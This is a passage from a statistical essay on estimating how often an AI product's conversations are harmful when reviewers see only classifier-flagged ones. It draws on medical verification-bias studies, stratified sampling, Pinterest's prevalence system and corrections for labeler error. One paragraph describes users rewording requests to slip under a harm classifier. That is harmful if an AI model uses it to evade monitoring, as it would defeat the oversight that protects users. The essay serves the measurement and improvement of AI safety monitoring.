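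The usual reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that a single estimate also depends on a choice. Reporting 3.7% assumes that ψ is exactly 1, and the log provides no more evidence for that value than for 1/2 or 2. If a range is stated, someone who knows the queue can at least object that its limits are too narrow. With a breakdown value, the analyst doesn't have to choose limits, but readers still have to judge whether the value is plausible.

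This reply is a convincing defense of reporting a range instead of a single estimate, but the range is still not a measurement. Manski and Molinari reached a similar view about infection rates. They saw no credible basis for the stronger assumptions that would have narrowed their bounds, so they left those assumptions out and called for random testing of the population.

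## Medical studies in which mainly positive tests were verified

Medical researchers face the same gap in their data when doctors use a quick screening test to choose who gets a definitive examination, such as a biopsy. The screening test corresponds to the classifier, and the biopsy corresponds to human review. People who test negative seldom have a biopsy, so nobody knows how many of them are ill. A researcher who calculates the test's accuracy from biopsied patients alone will usually overestimate its sensitivity (the medical term for recall) and underestimate its specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative). Statisticians call this error "verification bias".

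For more than 40 years, medical researchers have been correcting for the bias that arises when doctors verify mainly positive tests. In a few studies, doctors also examined many people whose tests were negative, so we can compare the corrected estimates with what the doctors found.

### The Begg and Greenes correction

The standard correction comes from a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with a hypothetical program that screens 500 patients for cancer by imaging:

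| Scan | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer found | Estimated cancers in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 66.7 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| All | 500 | 115 | 55 | 116.7 |

Of the 55 patients with confirmed cancer, 50 had abnormal scans, so the uncorrected sensitivity is 91%. But doctors biopsied three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones. The correction applies the cancer rate among biopsied patients to everyone with the same scan result, which gives the last column. Sensitivity falls to 66.7 / 116.7, or 57%, and specificity rises from 58% to 91%.

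To derive the correction, let *T* be 1 for a positive test and 0 for a negative one. *Y* is now 1 if the person has the disease, and *R* is 1 if the person had the definitive examination. Bayes' theorem gives

sensitivity = P(*T* = 1) P(*Y* = 1 | *T* = 1) / [P(*T* = 1) P(*Y* = 1 | *T* = 1) + P(*T* = 0) P(*Y* = 1 | *T* = 0)].

The researcher knows everyone's test result, but not the disease rate among people with each result. If only the test result affected who was examined, the researcher can use the disease rate among examined people with that result, P(*Y* = 1 | *T*, *R* = 1). If age also affected who was examined, the researcher can do the same within each combination of test result and age.

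The denominator is the overall disease rate, so the correction is the same as the conditional estimate with the test result as the only recorded variable. In the example, it gives an overall cancer rate of 23%. The rate among biopsied patients is 48%, and confirmed cancers make up 11% of all patients.

The calculation requires examining at least one person who tested negative, because otherwise the disease rate among negatives can't be estimated. The same problem arises when reviewers see only conversations that score above a fixed threshold.

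The correction also requires that labels be missing at random. Suppose doctors biopsied 40 of the patients with normal scans because they had worrying symptoms, and only 2.5% of the other 360 patients with normal scans have cancer. The normal group then contains 14 cancers instead of the estimated 50, and the true sensitivity is 83%. The corrected estimate is more than 25 points too low, a larger error than that of the uncorrected estimate, which was 8 points too high.

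Newer methods still assume that labels are missing at random. For example, *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) proposes two resampling methods that address weaknesses in an earlier method, but both rely on this assumption.

### When doctors find few missed cases

The correction can fail even when its assumptions hold. In their example, Cronin and Vickers fixed the number of biopsies and varied only how many of the 40 patients with normal scans had cancer. The overall rates below follow from the same numbers.

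| Cancers among the 40 | Corrected sensitivity | Corrected overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57% | 23% |
| 4 | 63% | 21% |
| 3 | 69% | 19% |
| 2 | 77% | 17% |
| 1 | 87% | 15% |
| 0 | 100% | 13% |

Each of these patients represents ten, so one biopsy result can change the estimated sensitivity by 13 points. Chance could easily produce a change that large. With five cancers in 40 biopsies, the 95% interval for the cancer rate among patients with normal scans is 4% to 27%.

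Cronin and Vickers then simulated a screening study of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the disease. Test scores followed a log-normal distribution and were higher on average among the sick. They measured the test's accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen sick person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, and set the true AUC to 0.750. Each person's chance of being examined depended only on their score, so labels were missing at random. When 10% of people were examined, that chance rose from 0.6% in the lowest tenth of scores to 34% in the highest.

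In five runs on the same simulated population, the corrected AUC ranged from 0.550, barely better than chance, to 0.852. The researchers then repeated the whole simulation 2,000 times for each of several examination rules:

| Share examined | Who was examined | Runs with no sick person found in the lowest fifth of scores | Middle 95% of corrected AUCs | 95% intervals containing the true AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
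| 100% | Everyone | – | 0.728 to 0.774 | 95% |
| 10% | Mostly high scores | 83% | 0.577 to 0.860 | 77% |
| 30% | Mostly high scores | 41% | 0.677 to 0.813 | 89% |
| 60% | Mostly high scores | 1% | 0.713 to 0.786 | 93% |
| 10% | Spread more evenly | 25% | 0.677 to 0.820 | 93% |
| 60% | Almost only the top six-tenths | 98% | 0.552 to 0.819 | 67% |

When only 10% of people were examined, most of them high scorers, the corrected AUC averaged 0.758, so the correction had little bias. But the estimate from any single study could be far off. Cronin and Vickers calculate that such a study of 5,000 people is about as precise as a study of 100 people who are all examined.

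The last two rows are the most relevant to a review queue. Examining 60% of people gave worse results than examining 10% when almost none of the 60% had low scores. The number of missed cases that doctors find among low scorers matters more than the total number of examinations.

Confidence intervals don't reliably reveal the problem. Cronin and Vickers used bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed data. If the data contain no missed cases, neither will the new samples, so each one gives a sensitivity of 100%. This happened in a published study of a self-collected swab test for cervical cancer, in which 122 of 435 women had the definitive examination. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

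By contrast, a heart-imaging study of 14,273 patients was hardly affected because doctors had found 32 missed cases. Its corrected sensitivity was 65%, and would have been 68% with 25 missed cases or 62% with 40.

### Rare harm in an AI log

A company that reviews a few unflagged conversations is likely to be in the same position as the swab study. Harm is much rarer in the running example than disease was in the simulation, and each unflagged conversation that reviewers read represents many more that they don't. Suppose that *q*, the harm rate among unflagged conversations, is 0.1%, and the company labels a random 1,000 of the 990,000 unflagged conversations. It would get one of these results in 98% of months:

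| Harmful among the 1,000 | Chance of this result | Estimated recall | Estimated harmful-output rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 100% | 0.40% |
| 1 | 37% | 80% | 0.50% |
| 2 | 18% | 67% | 0.60% |
| 3 | 6% | 57% | 0.70% |

The estimated rate could rise from 0.40% to 0.60% between two months in which neither the model nor its users changed.

Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, study a medical setting very similar to the review queue. Hospitals use algorithms to search electronic health records (EHRs) for patients with a particular condition, and clinicians check the results by reading charts. The proposed design is to read the charts of every patient the algorithm flags and a simple random sample of the rest. If reviewers read *m* of *N* unflagged records and find a share *p̂* with the condition,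 the estimated number of missed cases is *Np̂*, with standard error

*N* × √[ (1 − *m*/*N*) × *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) / (*m* − 1) ].

If reviewers found one harmful conversation in the sample of 1,000, the company would estimate that it had missed 990 harmful conversations, with a standard error of about 990. The method's 95% interval for recall would run from 36% to 97%. If reviewers found ten in a sample of 10,000, the estimate would still be 990, but the standard error would fall to 311 and the interval for recall would narrow to between 69% and 88%.

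If reviewers find no harm in 1,000 conversations, *p̂* and the standard error are both zero, and a company that relied on the formula would report a recall of 100% with no uncertainty. An exact calculation shows that this result is compatible with a *q* of up to about 0.3% at the 95% level. At that upper limit, there would be nearly 3,000 missed conversations and recall would be 57%.

### Fine-needle tests for breast cancer

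The correction made a large difference in a study of fine-needle aspiration, in which doctors draw cells from a breast tumor through a thin needle. El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret (2022), in *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, analyzed 1,820 tumors from a French cancer center. The needle test was positive for 842 and negative for 771. The main comparison left out the rest, which had suspect or inadequate results. Pathologists had examined tissue from 804 of the positives but only 139 of the negatives.

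Of those 139 tumors, 24 (17%) were malignant. Applying that rate to the other 632 negatives added an estimated 109 missed cancers, which lowered the sensitivity estimate from 97% to 86%. Multiple imputation, which fills in each missing result several times using a statistical model, gave 87%.

But the same study contains strong evidence that the correction went too far. Doctors followed 472 of the 632 unexamined negatives with breast imaging for 18 months and diagnosed cancer in only one. The correction implies about 80 cancers in that group. If follow-up detects about 85% of cancers, as El Chamieh and colleagues assumed, missed cancers can't account for the difference. If the follow-up diagnoses were right, and the 160 tumors with no follow-up had the 17% cancer rate implied by the correction, the sensitivity would be about 94%.

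The likely reason is that the researchers had no access to the physical examination findings. Doctors sent tissue to pathologists if the needle test, the imaging or the physical examination looked suspicious, so the negatives that pathologists examined were probably more worrying than the others. The two methods agreed because both assumed that labels were missing at random, so their agreement is not evidence that the assumption was true.

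Using follow-up to check people who missed the main examination can bias the estimate in either direction if the two methods give different answers. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023) call this differential verification bias in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*. An AI company would run the same risk if human reviewers labeled its flagged conversations and a language model labeled the rest.

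Verifying a random sample of negatives makes the correction far more credible. In *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* (Rwebembera, Spaziani and colleagues, 2026), nurses in Uganda screened 11,198 schoolchildren for rheumatic heart disease with handheld ultrasound. Experts then examined all 522 children who screened positive and 3,301 of those who screened negative, drawn at random within age groups. Among the examined children, screening had caught 80.3% of cases. Correcting for the negatives who were not examined lowered this sensitivity to 60.0% (95% interval 46.6% to 73.5%). The researchers had planned the study assuming a sensitivity of 92%. The missed cases were mostly at an early stage, and none were advanced.

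### Three prostate tests and one unflagged man

The IP1-PROSTAGRAM study gave 403 men three screening tests for prostate cancer: an MRI, an ultrasound and a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA). Doctors recommended a biopsy to men who tested positive on any of them. This resembles a review queue fed by three classifiers. Doctors biopsied 166 men and found clinically significant cancer in 16. Of the 237 men they did not biopsy, 220 had tested negative on all three.

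Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, extended the Begg and Greenes correction to all eight combinations of results:

| Test | Sensitivity, uncorrected | Sensitivity, corrected | Specificity, uncorrected | Specificity, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | 87.5% | 87.9% | 50.7% | 78.9% |
| Ultrasound | 56.3% | 56.3% | 49.3% | 78.0% |
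| PSA | 37.5% | 36.4% | 80.7% | 91.6% |

The estimated share of men with significant cancer was 9.6% among those biopsied but 4.5% among all 403. Two versions of multiple imputation gave 4.7% and 4.0%.

The sensitivities, though they look stable, depend on one man's biopsy result. He was the only participant who had a biopsy after three negative tests, and he had it because separate software had found a suspicious area on his MRI scan. The biopsy found no significant cancer, so the correction assigned none to the 220 men who had the same test results but no biopsy. If the biopsy had found significant cancer, the correction would have assigned it to all 220 and put the overall rate at 59%.

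One negative biopsy is very weak evidence about 220 other men. If 5% of them had significant cancer, a man chosen at random from the group would still have a negative biopsy 95% of the time. But there would be 11 more cancers, and the sensitivity of MRI would be about 55%, well below the published 95% interval of 69% to 100%. Day and colleagues recommend that future studies examine a random sample of the men who test negative.

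### Men below the PSA cut-off

Doctors in the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial biopsied many men whose tests were negative. They normally recommended a biopsy only if a man's PSA exceeded 4.0 nanograms per milliliter or a physical examination was abnormal. In this trial, after seven years, they also recommended a biopsy to every man who had not been diagnosed with cancer, whatever his PSA.

Coltman, Crawford and colleagues (2004), in *Prevalence of prostate cancer among men with a prostate-specific antigen level*, report on 2,950 men in the placebo group who had never had a PSA above 4.0 or an abnormal examination. Biopsies found cancer in 449 of them, or 15.2%. The rate fell gradually with the PSA level:

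| PSA (ng/ml) | Men with cancer |
|---|---|
| 3.1 to 4.0 | 26.9% |
| 2.1 to 3.0 | 23.9% |
| 1.1 to 2.0 | 17.0% |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 10.1% |
| Up to 0.5 | 6.6% |

A company that reviews only conversations scoring above a hard threshold never gets labels like these. They support the assumption, used earlier to bound the harmful-output rate, that cases never become more common as the score falls. The stronger assumption, that the rate at least halves from each band to the next, fails here at every step. An analyst who had assumed a steep fall below the cut-off would have missed most of these cancers.

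Ankerst, Chi and colleagues, in *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level*, calculated the test's accuracy from a larger part of the placebo group. A cut-off of 4.1 had a sensitivity of only 20.5%, so about four in five of the detected cancers were in men with a lower PSA. The physical examination could still have flagged some of these men. If a harm classifier had the same recall, the 4,000 confirmed conversations in the running example would imply about 15,500 missed ones and a harmful-output rate of 2%. There is no particular reason to expect a modern classifier to perform like the PSA test, but the queue's records would not rule it out.

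The trial also provides a rough check on an earlier correction. In 2003, Punglia and colleagues corrected PSA data from 6,691 men, only 11% of whom had biopsies. Bradley, Palomaki and Gutman (2013) report in *PCA3 Testing for the Diagnosis and Management of Prostate Cancer* that, for men under 60, the correction lowered the sensitivity at a cut-off of 4.1 from 43% to 18% and raised the AUC from 0.69 to 0.86. The trial's sensitivity of 20.5% was close to the corrected figure, but its AUC of 0.678 was much lower than the corrected one.

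The trial enrolled older men with low initial PSA levels, which may explain part of the difference in AUC. Small numbers may explain more of it. Cronin and Vickers infer that Punglia's data contained no cancers among younger men with a PSA below 0.9. They calculate that finding one cancer among the estimated 2,300 such men could have lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.78, and that the trial's results imply there were well over 100.

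About a third of the men in the trial analysis by Ankerst and colleagues never had a biopsy, and those who agreed to one may have differed from the rest. Many of the cancers might also never have caused illness. In *Tips from Other Journals*, Zepf relays the caution that autopsy studies had led doctors to expect a rate of about 15%, and that cancers in men with low PSA are less likely to be clinically significant. Only 67 of the 449 cancers were high-grade, affecting 2.3% of the men examined.

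The missed cases were also milder on average. High-grade tumors made up 25% of the cancers in the top PSA band but 12.5% of those in the bottom band. A company may find the same pattern if its classifier catches blatant violations and misses borderline ones, so it should estimate the rate of severe harm separately.

### Differences between patients and users

Some users reword their requests until the classifier stops flagging them, whereas a tumor does not adapt to a PSA cut-off. Suppose a company has measured a recall of 80%, with 4,000 harmful conversations flagged and 990 missed. The next month, users share a style of wording that keeps 1,000 more harmful conversations below the threshold, so reviewers confirm only 3,000. Dividing by the old recall gives an estimate of 3,750, an apparent fall of a quarter, although the true number is still 4,990.

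PSA scores can also change for reasons unrelated to cancer. *Sensitivity and specificity of prostate-specific antigen for prostate cancer detection* (2006) notes that finasteride, the drug tested in the trial, roughly halves a man's PSA. A level of 6 would fall to 3, below the usual cut-off. But the trial's staff knew who had been assigned the drug and could analyze those men separately. A company seldom knows which users have found a wording that lowers their conversations' scores, so it needs to measure recall repeatedly.

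The definition of a case is also more stable in medicine than in AI monitoring. The World Heart Federation published criteria for rheumatic heart disease in 2012 and revised them in 2023, while an AI company can change its policy mid-month. If a wider policy raised the number of conversations counted as harmful from 4,000 to 4,500 among those flagged, and from 990 to 1,980 among the rest, recall would fall from 80% to 69% with no change in the classifier or the conversations.

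The company can check negative results more safely than doctors can. Cronin and Vickers suggest examining a random sample of people who test negative, but warn that this would subject people with no sign of disease to unnecessary procedures and possible complications. Patients can also refuse, as 17 men with positive tests did by withdrawing from IP1-PROSTAGRAM before their biopsies. Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations takes staff time and intrudes on users' privacy, but carries no medical risk.

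## Random samples that include unflagged content

The most direct way to estimate *q*, the harm rate among unflagged conversations, is to have people label a random sample of them. This takes fewer reviews than one might expect from the volume of unflagged traffic.

### An audit that finds nothing

In the running example, let reviewers read 3,000 of the 990,000 unflagged conversations, drawn at random, and find no harm. The chance of this result is (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit on *q* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

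(1 − *q*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *q* ≈ 0.1%.

If *q* were any higher, more than 95% of such samples would contain at least one harmful conversation. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3 divided by the number of reviews, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

The harmful-output rate is therefore at most 0.4% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.5%, and recall is at least 80%. Without the audit, the rate could have been anywhere from 0.4% to 99.4%. The limit hardly depends on the volume of traffic, so a product with 100 times as many conversations would also need only 3,000 reviews to get the same limit.

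An audit that finds some harm is nearly as informative:

| Harmful among the 3,000 | Estimated *q* | Estimated harmful-output rate | 95% upper limit on that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.40% | 0.50% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.43% | 0.56% |
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.47% | 0.61% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.50% | 0.66% |
| 9 | 0.30% | 0.70% | 0.92% |

An audit of this size would find no harmful conversations about three times in four under the steep curve from the hard-threshold example. Under the long-tailed curve, it would find about nine on average, and only about one audit in 8,000 would find none.

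An audit that finds no harm is weak evidence if the reviewers would have missed the harm. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many AI agent transcripts someone must read without finding a flaw to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% contain one. The number is 59 if the reader catches every flaw, about 75 if the reader catches 80%, and about 120 if the reader catches 50%. The same adjustment applies to the 3,000 reviews. If reviewers catch 80% of harm, the upper limit on *q* rises to 0.125% and the limit on the total rises to 0.52%.

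A count of zero failures can be misleading when it comes from an automated check. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports that an automated check of a food-ordering agent passed all 100 test conversations in one batch. By the rule of three, that result would put the failure rate below 3%, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

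When some conversations are more likely to be drawn than others, the analyst weights each one by the inverse of its inclusion probability π, as in the earlier example with three score groups. For a random sample, survey statisticians call the result the Horvitz–Thompson estimate:

estimated number = sum of *Y* / π over the sampled conversations.

A harmful conversation with probability π of being sampled adds 1/π to the sum if it is sampled and nothing otherwise, so it adds 1 on average over all possible draws. The average of the whole sum is therefore the true number of harmful conversations. This result requires no model of harm, because we treat the labels as fixed and only the draw as random. It does require every harmful conversation to have a nonzero chance of selection (positivity), since one that can't be selected is never counted.

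The Hansen–Hurwitz estimate suits a sample made up of *m* separate draws, in which the same conversation can come up twice. If a conversation has probability *p* of selection on each draw, then

estimated number = (1 / *m*) × sum of *Y* / *p* over the draws.

In an audit of 3,000 draws, a harmful conversation with a one-in-500,000 chance of selection on each draw would add 500,000 / 3,000, or about 167 conversations, to the estimate. The two methods nearly agree when the sample is a small part of the traffic, because π is then close to *m* × *p*. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) uses this approximation at Pinterest, where the system draws each item at most once.

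Both estimates are right on average, but a single month's result can be far off if a few conversations carry very large weights. The inclusion probabilities a company chooses therefore determine how much it learns from each review.

### Dividing the reviews between score groups

A classifier's misses are often concentrated just below its threshold, and a stratified sample can take advantage of this. The analyst sorts the unflagged conversations into groups (strata), draws at random within each, and adds up the estimates. Let the company's 990,000 unflagged conversations fall into two groups:

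| Group | Conversations | Harm rate | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold | 40,000 | 2% | 800 |
| All others | 950,000 | 0.02% | 190 |
| All unflagged | 990,000 | 0.1% | 990 |

With *N* conversations, harm rate *h* and *n* reviews in each group, the standard error of the estimated number of missed conversations is

√[ sum over groups of *N*² × *h*(1 − *h*) / *n* ].

It is smallest when each group's share of the reviews is proportional to *N* × √[*h*(1 − *h*)]. This quantity is 5,600 for the group near the threshold and about 13,430 for the others, so the best split of 3,000 reviews is about 880 and 2,120. Other splits do worse:

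| Reviews near the threshold | Reviews elsewhere | Standard error of the missed count |
|---|---|---|
| About 120 (simple random sample) | About 2,880 | 571 |
| 880 | 2,120 | 348 |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 376 |
| 2,500 | 500 | 611 |
| 2,900 | 100 | 1,347 |

A simple random sample would need about 8,100 reviews to match the best split. The company can't work out the best split in advance because it doesn't know the harm rates, but an even split is nearly as good. Reading mostly conversations near the threshold is worse than ignoring the scores, because with only 100 reviews elsewhere, each harmful conversation found in those 100 would count as 9,500.

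The best split also has a weakness that the standard error doesn't show. In about 65% of audits, reviewers would find no harm in the 2,120 conversations sampled from the large group, and the estimate would then leave out all 190 harmful conversations there. The company should report a separate upper limit on the number of harmful conversations in that group. If reviewers found none, the rule of three would put that limit at about 1,340.

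Wei and colleagues recommend labeling a small pilot sample in each group to estimate the best split when the rates are unknown. They add one imaginary harmful item and one harmless one to each group's pilot results, so that a group where the pilot found no harmful items still gets more reviews. They tested the method on 1.7 million news-site comments and a crude filter that removed comments containing any of ten keywords. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. The best stratified design needed about half as many labels as a simple random sample to estimate the toxic share of the remaining comments to within 20%, while the worst designs did not reduce the number of labels needed.

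The savings were smaller on Reddit. Wei and colleagues looked for personal attacks in six forums, labeling 50 comments in each of eight score groups per forum. They calculated that stratifying would cut the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%. The savings are larger in the worked example because 81% of the missed harm is in 4% of the traffic. The Reddit result is still encouraging because the classifier that sorted the comments was trained on a different forum. A poor classifier makes a stratified estimate less efficient but can't bias it, because people supply the labels and the draw within each group is random.

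The number of conversations a company must review depends on which figure it wants to estimate. Wei and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate of 0.1% to within 20% of its true value requires a simple random sample of 95,941 items. The company would need a sample that large to measure *q* itself that closely. To measure the harmful-output rate to within 20%, it needs to review only about 3,800 unflagged conversations, because it has already counted the 4,000 harmful ones in the queue, which make up most of the total.

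### Pinterest's daily sample

Pinterest has run a measurement system of this kind every day for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. Each item of content gets a sampling weight:

weight = views^ν × (score^γ + ε).

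The score comes from the company's existing safety classifiers. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and scores affect the draw, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The floor ε is a small positive number that keeps every item eligible, even if its score is zero. An item with no score yet can receive the day's median score, so new content is eligible too.

For private chats, the number of views is not used, so a conversation's chance of being drawn is proportional to its score plus the floor. With a floor of 0.01, an unflagged conversation scoring 0.79 would be 80 times as likely to be drawn as one scoring zero. If reviewers found harm in both, the one scoring zero would count 80 times as much in the estimate.

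The system can draw its sample in a single pass through the day's log. For each item, it generates a random number *U* between 0 and 1 and calculates −ln(*U*) / weight. It keeps the *m* items with the smallest results, which tend to be those with large weights. It also stores the cutoff τ between the kept items and the rest, which is used to calculate each item's inclusion probability, approximately 1 − e^(−weight × τ). An AI company could use the same procedure to draw a sample before it deletes any text, without knowing how many conversations there will be that month.

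Pinterest uses the scores only to choose which items to sample. A language model labels each sampled item according to the written policy, and Pinterest divides each label by the item's chance of selection to estimate prevalence. Changing the enforcement threshold therefore doesn't affect how Pinterest measures prevalence, although it would change a count of confirmed cases.

Compared with sampling by views alone, using the scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. A sample with more violating items usually gives a more precise estimate. Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence levels confidential, and the published evidence on precision comes mainly from a simulation with 300,000 items, 0.5% of which broke the policy.

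With 10,000 labels per sample, raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the violating share of the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the 95% interval about 46% narrower. Raising γ to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sample was violating, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. The sample was by then mostly high-scoring items, so the few low-scoring items had very large weights. The effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted labels that would be about as informative, fell to about 1% of the labels collected.

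The researchers also simulated a classifier whose scores had become less accurate, as could happen when users change their habits. A moderate loss of accuracy widened the interval by 27% and a severe loss by 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate. This lack of bias is the main advantage over extrapolating from the review queue, where such a change would bias the estimate.

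The simulation tested the method under fairly favorable conditions, however. Even under severe drift, violating items scored 0.50 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. A company worried about coded language has to consider a whole style of harm that scores near zero. The estimate would still be right on average, but most samples would contain none of that harm and a few would produce large overestimates. The company should choose a higher floor than the one in a million used in the simulation.

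Xu and colleagues reuse the daily sample to compare versions of the product. They divide the scores into bands, estimate the violation rate in each band once, and multiply each rate by the share of a version's views that fall in that band. In about 300 checks, the method's 95% interval contained the estimate from direct labeling 92% of the time. But the method overstated the effect of a filter that removed high-scoring items, estimating a drop in prevalence of 1.03 percentage points, compared with 0.70 from direct labeling. It assumes that items with the same score are equally likely to be violations in both versions. This may not hold when an AI company compares two models, because the new model may produce harmful answers in a style that the classifier scores lower.

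### Correcting for wrong labels

So far the reviewers' labels have been correct. Labelers, whether people or models, make two kinds of error. Let *r* be the share of harmful conversations they label harmful, and *f* the share of harmless ones they label harmful, called the false-positive rate. If the true harm rate is *h*, the labels show an apparent rate of

*a* = *r* × *h* + *f* × (1 − *h*).

Solving for *h* gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

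*h* = (*a* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes *r* is greater than *f*, meaning the labeler does better than random guessing.

When harm is rare, false positives distort the estimated rate far more than missed cases do. Dobi and colleagues give the example of a true rate of 0.1% and a labeler that catches 90% of violations, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The labeler correctly identifies violations amounting to 0.09% of all items and wrongly labels another 0.1% as violating, so the apparent rate is 0.19%, nearly double the true one. Missing a tenth of the violations can lower the estimate by a tenth at most.

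Reviewer errors distort the estimate much more for unflagged conversations than for flagged ones. If reviewers correctly label 90% of harmful conversations but also label 5% of harmless ones as harmful, correcting the queue's measured precision of 40% gives (0.40 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 41%, which raises the number of harmful flagged conversations from 4,000 to about 4,120. In the unflagged sample, where the true rate is 0.1%, the same reviewers would label 5.1% of conversations harmful. Without correction, the estimated rate across all conversations would be about 5.4%, more than ten times the true rate.

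The simplest remedy for false positives is to have a second reviewer check every positive. If an audit of 3,000 conversations finds three real cases, a 0.1% false-positive rate would add about three false alarms, and the second reviewer can read all six conversations in a few minutes. Missed cases are harder to find because they could be anywhere among the other 2,994.

When there are too many positives to recheck, the company can use the Rogan–Gladen correction instead, but this requires a very accurate value of *f*. If the company estimates *f* from 1,000 harmless conversations and finds one false alarm, the estimate is 0.1% with a standard error of 0.1%, which is as large as the harm rate it wants to measure. Reducing the standard error to 0.01% would take 100,000 harmless conversations. Pinterest therefore plans its validation samples around the number of harmless items. It normally publishes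 the uncorrected rate, but applies the correction when *f* exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate or when the labeler's bias could be mistaken for a real trend.

The correction can also return impossible answers. If *f* is 0.1% and the apparent rate from the labels is 0.05%, the corrected rate is negative. If the apparent rate is zero, the corrected rate can't be positive, whatever the labeler's recall. Zhang and colleagues faced this problem with the ordering agent, whose automated check reported no failures, so only human review could show how many defects there were.

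### Why error rates need a random sample

The classifier's recall can't be estimated from flagged conversations alone. The classifier flagged every harmful conversation in the queue, so its recall there is 100% by construction.

A second labeler's recall can be almost as misleading if the company measures it on the queue. Suppose a language model catches 95% of the 4,000 confirmed harmful conversations but only half of the 990 that the classifier missed, because those use disguised wording. If the model labels all unflagged conversations without false alarms, it finds 495 harmful ones. Dividing by 95% gives an estimate of 521, little more than half of the true 990. The false-positive rate measured on the queue would also be wrong, probably too high, because the harmless conversations there looked suspicious enough to be flagged.

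The Rogan–Gladen formula requires the error rates that apply to the traffic under study. Pinterest estimates these rates by sending a random part of each daily sample to human reviewers and using the same weights as in the main estimate.

Mohl and colleagues built scanners, language-model programs that search agents' transcripts for flaws in the tests the agents are taking. To save time, reviewers read roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged transcripts from each benchmark where possible, although far more transcripts were unflagged overall. One scanner, built on GPT-5.4, caught 14 of the 20 ambiguous answer formats in the reviewed sample, or 70%. When the researchers weighted each transcript by the inverse of its chance of selection, the estimated recall fell to 25%, with a 95% interval of 13% to 51%, because the six missed cases represented many more among the transcripts that nobody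 had read.

The researchers estimate that measuring a scanner's recall to within about 8.5 percentage points requires around 100 verified positives, if the true recall is 85%. When 10% of transcripts contain a flaw, finding that many requires screening about 1,000 transcripts. In the running example, 0.1% of unflagged conversations are harmful, so finding 100 harmful ones would require reviewing about 100,000. Even with uneven sampling, the researchers struggled to reach 100 positives for each type of flaw. Their reviewers could also consult the scanners' output, which may have inflated the agreement between the human labels and the scanners.

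### Model graders in place of reviewers

A language model can label far more conversations than people can. Dobi and colleagues report that using a model cut Pinterest's labeling costs by more than 90% and its turnaround time about 15-fold. They compared the model's labels and a single trained reviewer's labels with those of policy experts. In one policy area, a majority vote of three model labels missed more violations than the reviewer did (recall was 5.0 percentage points lower), but its false-positive rate was 2.7 points lower. In another, both figures were within a point of the reviewer's. A majority vote of three people beat a single reviewer in both areas, so human labels also need checking.

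These results also show why a company can't apply error rates from a test set to ordinary traffic. The model panel's false-positive rate was 2.7 points lower than the human reviewer's, so the human reviewer's must have been at least 2.7%. At that rate, false alarms in ordinary traffic would outnumber real cases many times over in any rare policy area. The test set probably contained many borderline items, for which high error rates are normal.

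Relins and Birks (2026) show how much correction a model's labels may need in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*. They used a small language model to search 2,977 incident logs from a British police force for signs of four problems. They then reviewed 250 segments of text by hand and adjusted the results for the error rates they found.

| Indicator | Share of incidents, model labels | Share after correction | 95% interval |
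|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% | 19.4% to 26.7% |
| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% | 3.7% to 6.5% |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% | 6.3% to 10.3% |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% | 2.1% to 4.0% |

The uncorrected figure for homelessness was more than three times too high, because the model tended to count anyone away from home, including people in hospitals and hotels. The rarest indicators needed the largest proportional corrections, as the formula for false positives predicts.

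The intervals may still be too narrow. Reviewers checked 171 segments that the model had labeled as having no evidence of homelessness and found no missed cases. Relins and Birks calculated their intervals by resampling the reviewed segments, but resampling can't account for missed cases when the sample contains none, as in the swab study of cervical cancer. By the rule of three, up to about 1.7% of those labels could be wrong, which would add roughly 1.6 percentage points to an estimate of 2.9%.

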